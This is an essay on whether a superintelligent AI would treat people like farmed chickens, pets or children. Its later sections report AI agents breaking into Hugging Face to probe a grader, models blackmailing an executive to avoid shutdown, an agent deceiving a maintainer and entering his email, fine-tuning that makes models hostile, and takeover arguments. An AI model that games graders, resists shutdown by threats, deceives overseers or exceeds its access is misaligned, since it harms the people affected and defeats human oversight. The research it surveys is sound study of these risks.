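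People pay close attention to farmed chickens. Farmers control their light, temperature and feed, and breeders choose their parents. In 2014 Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised chickens of a 1957 strain and a 2005 strain on the same feed. At eight weeks the older strain averaged 0.9 kilograms and the newer one 4.2. Toby Knowles and colleagues reported in 2008 that more than a quarter of the British meat chickens they assessed, at about six weeks old, walked badly, and that about 3% could hardly walk at all. Farmers gain nothing from the lameness itself, which comes partly from breeding the birds to grow fast. People who know a great deal about chickens therefore harm them by using them, and that use has further harmful side effects.

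A farmer who doesn't care about chickens will still protect them when doing so is profitable. Suppose the farmer has 20,000 birds worth $4 each, and a disease would kill 5% of them. Vaccinating the flock costs $2,000 and saves 1,000 birds worth $4,000, so the farmer vaccinates. A slower-growing breed would prevent 5,000 cases of lameness but cost an extra $10,000. If lame birds sell for the same price as healthy ones, the farmer keeps the fast-growing breed. Someone who saw only the vaccinations might think the farmer cared about the birds.

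Butler claimed that people's use of meat had added far more to animals' happiness than it had taken away. Eating meat has certainly increased the number of animals raised for it. People now kill about 75 billion chickens a year, and the species is in no danger of extinction. Whether the chickens are better off depends on whether lives like theirs are better than none, but avoiding extinction is clearly not enough to make a species' future good.

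### What an AI could use people for

People can't live on sunlight, so they eat chickens. An AI runs on electricity, and human bodies are a very poor source of it. A resting adult gives off about 100 watts of heat, all of which comes from food. An engine working between a body at 37°C and a room at 20°C could turn at most about 5% of that heat into work (1 − 293/310, with temperatures in kelvin), or about 5 watts. Burning the same food in an ordinary power station would produce about 35 watts.

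An AI might also use people as workers until machines became cheaper, or study them to predict and persuade them. It would have less reason to do either as it grew stronger.

An AI might have a more lasting use for people if its goal involved them directly. Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings. If an AI came to want approving ratings from living people as an end in itself, it would need people as an egg producer needs hens. It might breed people who were easy to please, as breeders produced chickens that put on weight quickly. Nobody knows how likely such a goal is, and ratings from machines might satisfy the AI just as well. Still, this is one way an AI indifferent to people's welfare could keep them alive and make their lives miserable.

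Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, suggests that a superintelligence might value people's experiences, such as enjoying a meal or having their hearts broken, because it would have no body and couldn't fully reproduce them. He admits that being valued isn't always good for the valued, since some people value sharks for their fins and rhinoceroses for their horns.

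### Pets on their owners' terms

Many owners pay for treatment that keeps an old dog comfortable and earns them nothing, so they care about the dog. But they also decide whether it may have puppies and when a vet should put it down. Breeders have given bulldogs such large heads that many need people's help to give birth, much as Butler imagined machines needing people's help to reproduce. Katy Evans and Vicki Adams reported in 2010 that more than 80% of the bulldog litters in their British survey were born by caesarean section.

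Dogs descend from wolves, which people wiped out in Britain and almost wiped out in the United States outside Alaska. Many people who love dogs would not have wanted a wolf nearby. This supports Soares's worry that an AI with some fondness for humanity might prefer humans it had redesigned.

### AI as a mother

Hinton proposed a kinder relationship in August 2025, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas. He had previously put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%. Egan reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* that Hinton said technology companies were wrong to try to keep people "dominant" over "submissive" machines, because much smarter machines would find ways around any restrictions. He said they might control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy.

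Like Omohundro, Hinton expects any smart AI to adopt the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control. He therefore wants developers to make AIs that still care about people once the AIs are stronger than us. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’* quotes him as saying, "We need AI mothers rather than AI assistants." He called a baby's control over its mother the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

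A baby's control over its mother is limited, though. It can get her out of bed by crying, but she decides what it eats and whether it gets vaccinated. It influences her because she cares, and mostly when she thinks what it wants is good for it. Hinton's proposal might keep people safe and happy, but it would not solve Russell's gorilla problem, because an AI would still decide people's future.

Another objection is that evolution gave mothers this instinct for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that a gene for helping relatives tends to spread when

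*rB* > *C*

A gene for helping relatives spreads if *rB* > *C*, where *B* is the benefit to the relative and *C* the cost to the helper, both counted in surviving offspring, and *r* is how closely the two are related. For a mother and child *r* is one half, so a gene for maternal care spreads if the child gains more than twice what the mother loses. An AI shares no genes with people. Van Belle doubts that a superintelligence would favour its makers as family, because caring for relatives may be purely biological.

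The objection shows that AI won't develop care the way mothers did, but developers might still be able to train an AI to care. Adoptive parents can love children who are not related to them, and developers can reward an AI directly for helping people.

The harder problem is making the AI care about the right thing. Reed warblers feed a cuckoo chick that has pushed their own eggs out of the nest, partly because its rapid calls sound like a whole brood of warblers. If developers reward an AI when people smile or say they are satisfied, it might come to care about those signs instead of people's welfare.

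Hinton told the conference that he didn't know how to build a maternal instinct into AI, but that researchers had to work on it. After he repeated the idea at a New York summit in 2026, cognitive scientists argued about whether AI is a new kind of entity or just a prediction tool, according to TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026). An AI could give weight to people's welfare in its choices without feeling anything, so this question matters less for their safety than it might seem.

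### Whether the care would last

Hinton argued that even if a superintelligence could rewrite its own code, it wouldn't give up its maternal instinct, because most human mothers wouldn't switch off theirs to make life easier (Zhao, 2025). *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* quotes his reason that the AI mothers "don't want us to die" (Rogelberg, 2025). Omohundro reasoned the same way about the chess robot that protects its goal. An AI that cared about people would foresee that they might suffer if it stopped caring, so it would try to keep caring.

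But an AI that cared about smiles would also protect that goal and resist developers who tried to correct it. Omohundro's argument is a reason to expect lasting care only if developers get the care right before the AI is strong enough to stop them.

An AI could also accidentally fail to pass its care on to a successor. If each generation had a 98% chance of passing it on intact, the care would have about a 36% chance (0.98^50) of surviving 50 generations. A careful AI might do much better by testing each successor before releasing it. In October 2026, at the Starmus festival in Tenerife, Hinton himself questioned whether developers could make such care last, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026).

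Some AIs might never have such an instinct. The University of Toronto's *How should we live with AI?* describes Hinton's maternal AI as also protecting people from systems that don't care about them. It would have to be strong enough to stop those systems, and an AI that spends resources on people might fall behind one that doesn't.

### When care becomes overbearing

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, told CNN that the mother-and-baby comparison was the wrong way to frame the problem. She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who was briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI, would rather build collaborative relationships between people and AI than try to instil human values in it.

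Their concern is reasonable. Good parents let their children decide more as they grow up, and the children eventually leave home. But people might never catch up with a superintelligence, so it might never think them ready to make their own decisions. It could forbid mountaineering, motorcycles and perhaps elections because it really cared about people's safety.

Hinton thinks the alternative is worse. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said. Li's proposal also needs an AI that cares about people in some way, because a much stronger AI would respect their freedom only if it had a reason to. Her objection is best read as a claim about what the AI should care about, and an AI could in principle value people's freedom as well as their safety.

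### Good's rule

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), paraphrased a rule suggested by the statistician I. J. Good as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge liked the rule but said its game-theoretic payoff was hard to explain. For example, a chicken can't repay a farmer's kindness, and a superintelligence might not care how the farmer treated the chicken.

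Van Belle suggests that a superintelligence might treat people well in the hope that a still more advanced successor would treat it well in turn, an idea he calls "recurprocity". He has high confidence in this idea, though he says there is no empirical evidence for any of his principles.

Suppose an AI thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a stronger AI will take a tenth of its resources as punishment for killing people. Its expected loss from killing them is then one ten-thousandth of its resources. That is far more than the billionth it might lose by sparing them, so even an indifferent AI would leave them alive.

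But the stronger AI would need its own reason to punish. An AI that knew nothing stronger would ever exist would have no such reason, unless it cared. The next strongest AI could predict this and would have no punishment to fear, and the same reasoning would apply to each weaker AI in turn. Self-interest can therefore support the rule only while every AI thinks it might one day meet a stronger AI that follows the rule.

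The rule is also a problem for people who eat chicken. Van Belle concludes that people should behave better and offers a sample scorecard on which humanity scores well for paying for AI but badly for the quality of its training data. An AI with no moral concern for people would be unlikely to keep such a scorecard unless their conduct affected its plans.

### Carlsmith's bear and octopus

Carlsmith's essay *Gentleness and the Artificial Other* (2024), which compares AGIs to a second advanced species, also discusses Timothy Treadwell, who loved grizzly bears and spent 13 summers among them in Alaska. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend, Amie Huguenard. Werner Herzog, who made a documentary about Treadwell, saw no kinship or mercy in the bears' faces, only the indifference of nature.

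Carlsmith wants people to approach AIs gently and respectfully, but he takes the bear attack that killed Treadwell as a warning that AIs may not be gentle in return. He also expects AIs to be less alien than bears, because they learn from people and will understand them. This is limited reassurance, since poultry breeders understand chickens very well and still breed them for human use.

The happier case is Craig Foster, a diver who visited a wild octopus off South Africa almost every day for about a year, until she would reach out and touch him. When a shark tore off one of her arms, Foster did not intervene. An AI that treated people as he treated the octopus would leave them free to run their own lives, but it might let them come to terrible harm. Hinton's AI mother would be more likely to keep people safe by restricting their freedom.

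### A test of care and control

Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025), in *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, propose the Shepherd Test to tell whether an AI treats weaker agents as people treat animals. The name refers to how a shepherd looks after the flock but sometimes kills a sheep. The AI gets four scores between 0 and 1, for using the weaker agents, controlling them, caring for them and preserving itself. Care means help that brings the AI no direct benefit.

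To pass, the AI must score well above 0.5 on everything except care, which has a more moderate threshold. The thresholds and scores in the table are invented.

| | Threshold | AI like a farmer | AI like a mother |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Control | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Care | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| Self-preservation | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Result | | passes | fails |

Passing is therefore more of a warning than a recommendation, and Bouneffouf and colleagues call it a potentially dangerous threshold. They also expect an AI that passed to recognize and avoid the ethical risks of "domesticating" people, but their formula doesn't require this. They separately require the AI to justify its conduct morally, but people who raise animals for slaughter can do that too.

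In Bouneffouf and colleagues' main example, a household robot shares a home with a weaker cleaning robot, a faulty toy and a robotic pet that needs charging. The robot is rewarded only for how well the household runs. Taking the pet to the charger when this doesn't help the household might be evidence of care, but training on this reward alone gives the robot no incentive to develop care. They suggest running such tests in simulation and report no results.

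### Whether intelligence brings care

Van Belle has little confidence in the idea that beings become more moral as they become more sentient. He notes that power can corrupt, and that an AI might become very powerful without becoming more conscious. He is much more confident that superintelligences would differ widely in their morals and put their own needs ahead of people's.

Evidence from animals also counts against a simple link between intelligence and care. Crocodiles are not especially clever, but mothers carry their newly hatched young to the water in their jaws. Chimpanzees and bonobos are close relatives with similar intelligence, but their records of killing differ. In 2014, Michael Wilson and colleagues compared records from 18 chimpanzee and four bonobo communities and counted 152 known or suspected killings by chimpanzees and one suspected killing by bonobos.

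Since 1961 many countries have passed laws against cruelty on farms, but the number of chickens killed each year has risen more than tenfold. Cheap feed, new breeds and a growing demand for meat explain the increase much better than human intelligence, which changed little in that time.

Intelligence can still help a being that already cares. It can improve the decision rule's estimate of *L*, the welfare a victim would lose, without changing the weight *w*. Britain recognised lobsters and octopuses as sentient in a 2022 law after Jonathan Birch and colleagues reviewed more than 300 scientific studies. This gave people who already cared about animal suffering a new reason to worry about how cooks kill lobsters, but someone who gave animals no weight could read the same studies and still boil lobsters alive.

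## Whether harmful behaviour in today's AI systems looks like indifference or malice

Animals can only hint at how an AI might treat people. But some AI systems have already done harm, in the real world or in experiments, and researchers have read the reasoning those systems wrote out as they acted. None is a superintelligence, but their behaviour gives rough evidence of motive. As before, the informative cases are those in which the harm brings the agent nothing or leaves it worse off.

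### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model working on a task by itself, and told them to retrieve hidden data by exploiting particular flaws. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released model.

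Many agents on the board had tasks that were impossible as set. They had worked out how to produce the hidden data anyway, but they expected a grader to read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the grading worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have scored full marks with the data they already had.

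The investigators used AI tools to label why 100 agents joined the attack during the hour when joining peaked. Most agents had several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the grader or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
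| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

None of these reasons involves wanting to hurt Hugging Face or its customers. The agents broke in to get something they thought would help them, which makes this a case of harm through use.

A malicious agent might have joined the break-in for the same reasons, since it too stood to gain. A better test of malice came when one agent obtained access that would have let it delete or restart machines Hugging Face was running. Doing so would have hurt the company without helping the agent. The agent wrote that it should hold back because of the ethical risks. As far as the investigators know, it left the machines alone, though it kept using its stolen access.

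Other agents gave up a possible gain. One asked the board for consent to email a real researcher for a dataset, but dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it on the grounds that the email would manipulate an outsider. At least one agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. These agents may have given slight weight to people's interests, or they may have been following a rule learned in training.

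These scruples rarely changed what the agents did. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. One noted that breaking into outside systems went beyond its task, then wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Only a handful of agents considered alerting a human, and none did. If they cared about people at all, it was no more than Harris's pedestrian cares about ants.

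The agents treated one another better. Some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own results, because hundreds of others could use the information. An agent that wanted only a high score for itself would not have done this. One researcher suggested that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some settings, so their generosity may have been a trained habit. Either way, their cooperation is hardly reassuring for people, since it let the agents do things that none could have done alone.

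This evidence may make the agents' reasons look more innocent than they were. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long records, so they had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

### Blackmail in an invented company

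Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* experiments (2025) tested whether AI models would harm people when the models' own goals or continued operation were at stake. The experiments covered 16 leading models, including Anthropic's own and others from OpenAI and Google. The models controlled an email account in a simulated company, as TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) describes. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Several models usually threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

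The models were trying to remove the executive as an obstacle, although they used a threat instead of force. They did almost no harm when the researchers ran versions in which nobody planned to replace the model and its goal didn't conflict with the company's plans. Poachers reacted to dehorned rhinos in much the same way. A model that wanted to hurt the executive would still have had a reason to do so in those versions.

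The researchers deliberately left the models few harmless ways to achieve their goals, so the experiment can't show how often an AI would blackmail someone in a real office. The scenario also reads like a thriller, and a model trained on many stories about cornered machines might continue the plot whether or not it wanted to stay switched on.

### Hostility learned from insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues reported a result in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that is harder to explain by indifference. They took models already trained to be helpful and trained them further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave a user code with a security hole and didn't mention the hole. When the researchers then asked open-ended questions unrelated to code, the models sometimes praised dictators, recommended crimes or argued that AIs should enslave humans. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o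 and a coding model from the Chinese Qwen family, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

How often this happened depended on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and these models did not become hostile. Hostility largely disappeared when the training examples contained nearly identical insecure code but the user had asked for it for a security class. The hostility apparently depended on the implied intention behind the code.

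Suppose a user says they are bored and one of these models suggests something dangerous. The model gains nothing if the user gets hurt. Under the decision rule, an indifferent agent would have no reason to make that suggestion, so at face value it looks like malice.

But the models only produced text, and even on the selected questions, four in five answers did not count as misaligned. That would be odd if the models hated people. The extra training had also rewarded them for slipping something harmful into work that looked helpful, so they may have been doing what they had learned was their task.

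A stricter test would give such a model a task worth ten points and an unrelated chance to delete a stranger's files, which would lose it one point. If it deleted the files much more often than the same model without the bad training, and it understood what the files meant to their owner, that would be good evidence of malice.

### A villain the model already knew

The best explanation so far is that a model has already learned to represent villains before it receives the bad training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that was strongest when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" in the original model made its answers misaligned. On this account, a model has learned from its training text what sort of person hands over sabotaged code without a warning, and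 it begins to write as that sort of person on every subject, whereas insecure code provided for a security class suggests a teacher.

Nadaf tested this idea on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Before training it on harmful material, he had the model process the same text twice, as if spoken by a reckless person and then by a cautious one, and recorded how its internal activity differed. When he blocked this difference throughout the harmful training, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. When he added it to the original model, the share rose as high as 45.4%. Blocking or adding random patterns of the same size had no such effect.

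These results are strong but come from a single model. Blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, which may partly explain why it prevented the hostility. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the original contrast in the model's answers. His models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the version for a security class.

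In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origins of the villain persona. They trained four models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and the models then gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. In one model, strengthening a single internal pattern raised the rate to 62% without any harmful training. They then searched a million web pages for the texts that most strongly activated such patterns, and found many about villains, manipulation and domination.

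However, training models on these human-written texts did not reliably make them hostile. Training on questions and answers that another AI had written from the texts worked better, though even then at most about 11% of the models' answers were misaligned. Vetter and colleagues suggest that bad training may lead a model to take on a character it already knows when it acts as an assistant. They couldn't prove from their search that such web pages created the character, and other researchers have criticised the standard test for hostility as unrealistic.

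Other research examines why training makes a model behave badly on every subject instead of only in code. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites an argument by Soligo and colleagues that models learn general bad behaviour more easily than bad behaviour confined to one subject. This fits the villain account well, since a model that already has a villain to imitate needs only a small change to play one everywhere. *Knowingly Wrong* also builds on a finding that training on invalid solutions to maths problems, which are harmless in themselves, makes models more inclined to "evilness".

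### Learning from human writing

Developers train a language model to continue text from an enormous amount of human writing, including nurses' memoirs and torturers' confessions, before they train it to be a helpful assistant. The model might pick up people's motives in this way, including their cruelty. The gopher comparison leaves out this possibility, because a bulldozer driver learns nothing from gophers.

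Experience with language models weakens Bostrom's premise that a goal like calculating pi is probably easier to build into a machine than human values are. Developers have found it fairly easy to train these models to represent what people value in detail, but harder to make sure that those representations guide the models' behaviour. The representations also cover what hurts people as well as what comforts them. Still, both care and malice are easier to produce in a language model than in a machine built from scratch to calculate pi.

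The same research shows that developers can also make a model less misaligned. Vetter and colleagues cut misaligned answers in one badly trained model from about 23% to under 2% by strengthening a pattern connected with the assistant's role. The hostile models in these experiments became hostile because researchers deliberately made them so or trained them in unusual ways. Imitated malice is a real possibility, but there is much less evidence of it in ordinary use than of agents cheating or deceiving to finish a task.

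If an AI acted on imitated malice, whether it felt hatred would matter little in practice. An agent that controls a power station and consistently plays a villain does what the villain would do. It could also be worse than an indifferent AI, which has no reason to keep people alive in order to hurt them.

### How language models weigh animals

Language models may also imitate how people treat weaker creatures. In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), researchers gave models questionnaires and dilemmas that psychologists had used to measure people's prejudice against animals. Most models expressed slightly less prejudice than the average person. But they were more likely than people to choose to save one human over several animals.

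The researchers tentatively attribute this to the models putting more weight on mental ability than people do. When a dilemma described a human and an animal as equally capable, the models did not favour the human. They tended to save a more capable animal over a less capable human.

The models did not apply this principle consistently. They often accepted or elaborated on statements that devalued pigs, cows and chickens, but almost always refused to do so for cats, dogs and dolphins. Pigs do about as well as dogs on many tests of learning, so the models seem to have picked up this distinction from the human writing they were trained on.

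These results give some support to Eden's claim that a wider intelligence gap would bring more indifference, because an AI that had learned to tie moral weight to intelligence might give people less weight as its own intelligence grew beyond theirs. If the weight were proportional to ability, an AI a million times as capable as a person might value a person's life at a millionth of its own. That could be enough for a patient AI without rivals to spare humanity, but far too little for an AI racing against rivals to do the same.

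An AI could also learn a different principle, such as that anyone who can understand and value their own life counts fully, however clever others become. Many people believe something like this about one another, and don't think a professor's life is worth more than a child's. Answers to a questionnaire are also weak evidence of what a model would do with real power.

### Training for a high score

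Paul Christiano began his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", according to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*. He meant that AIs pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that people could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk for the next year alone was closer to 10% than to 1%.

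His explanation doesn't involve malice. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports the lecturers' argument that developers reward AI for getting a high score rather than teaching it to help people, and that AI is learning to game the grading. Suppose a model faces an impossible task and scores zero if it admits this. If it fakes a solution, it gains one point when the grader is fooled and loses three when the grader notices. If the grader catches 20% of fakes, faking earns 0.2 points on average (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3), so training encourages it. If the grader catches 30%, faking loses 0.2 points on average, and training encourages either honesty or better fakes.

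Christiano's example was an agent running on Anthropic's Claude that the UK's AI Security Institute had been testing. To complete its assignment, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. It then "ran into humans as an obstacle", as Christiano put it. It hid what it had done from the person who maintained the code, set up a second agent that posed as a user and argued that the code was reasonable, and broke into the maintainer's email. There is no sign that it wanted to hurt the maintainer, who mattered to it only as someone who might say no.

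In *The loss of control of AI*, the computer scientist Michael Cohen (2026) argues that an AI trained to maximise its long-term reward has a reason to take complete control of that reward if it is confident of succeeding. To do so, it would have to stop people from controlling the reward. He proposes several remedies, including AIs that are pessimistic, imitate people or look only a short way ahead, but says each seems to make the AI less capable.

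Two of these remedies have their own problems. An AI that imitates people might imitate the wrong ones, and Thompson warned that a short-sighted AI might loot people rather than tax them, as a patient one would.

Christiano's account explains the Hugging Face attack well, since almost all the agents were trying to find out how to satisfy a grader, but it explains their sacrifices for one another less well. Training may produce a mixture of motives, such as a drive to score well, a habit of cooperating and a few scruples. Nobody can yet predict which of these would dominate in a much more capable system.

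### Sceptical readings of the incidents

Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979 and now teaches at Stanford, thinks the public debate has become "a real clown show". In an October 2026 interview, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), he calls it "complete and absolute nonsense" to fear that AI systems will come alive, realise that people are exploiting them and wipe out humanity as an infestation. He compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite. He considers agents a different matter, but wants people to concentrate on near-term problems such as cybersecurity and product liability.

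Other experts made a similar point about the Hugging Face attack itself. According to VUB, a university in Brussels, its professor Ann Dooms said the agents hadn't developed malicious intentions, but had worked within an inadequate system for scoring them and detecting what they did. Bode's *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired* quotes Oli Buckley of Loughborough University as saying the models had not attacked "while twirling their digital moustache". In his view, they pursued a given objective too far.

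The evidence supports these sceptics on malice, but this doesn't count against the gopher argument, which also rejects the idea of a resentful machine. Agents attacked Hugging Face to improve their scores, and they didn't need to hold a grudge or come alive to do it. The infestation Kaplan describes also differs from the resentment, since treating people as pests would be a case of removal.

Kaplan and Christiano disagree about whether such behaviour could grow into a threat to humanity. Bode also quotes a security analysis that found the agents clumsy, repeating work they had already finished and producing many incoherent commands.

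Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, was far more alarmed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she writes that, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She fears that after another jump of the same size, agents might keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company and bring newer models into it. Her percentage is only an impression. But the agents were clumsy because their ability was limited, and that ability has been improving quickly. More capable agents with the same motives could do much more damage.

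### Dangers that come from people

Human decisions also contributed to the break-in. OpenAI had started a security investigation on 5 July, after heavy activity by its agents caused an outage, and had paused some tests. It approved a restart on 7 July, and by the next day agents were again exchanging unauthorised messages. Newport calls the experiments reckless. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he argues that people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do on the way.

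People can also use AI to hurt others on purpose. In June 2004 Marvin Heemeyer, who had a grudge against local officials and businesses in Granby, Colorado, drove an armoured bulldozer into 13 buildings. The malice was entirely Heemeyer's, since a bulldozer is indifferent to what it destroys. An AI that did whatever its user asked would be dangerous in the same way, even if its developers had solved the problem of making it obey.

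Malicious people have often lacked skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed more than a dozen people, but a more skilled group might have killed many more. A capable AI could supply some of the missing skill. It could also replace helpers who might refuse to take part or go to the police. A ruler planning a coup needs soldiers who will follow orders, but might need far fewer of them if machines could do their work.

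Other human attackers want money or secrets and are indifferent to whom they hurt. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, and that the AI had done most of the work.

Some remedies for an indifferent AI would make misuse easier. A perfectly obedient AI would never turn on its user, but it would help a murderer as readily as it would help a doctor. An AI that gave weight to everyone its actions affected would have a reason to refuse the murderer, though it might also refuse its developers when they tried to correct it. Its refusal would be little protection if the murderer could download the model and retrain it. Vetter and colleagues trained helpful models on only 5,400 examples of bad advice, and the models then sometimes voiced hostility to people.
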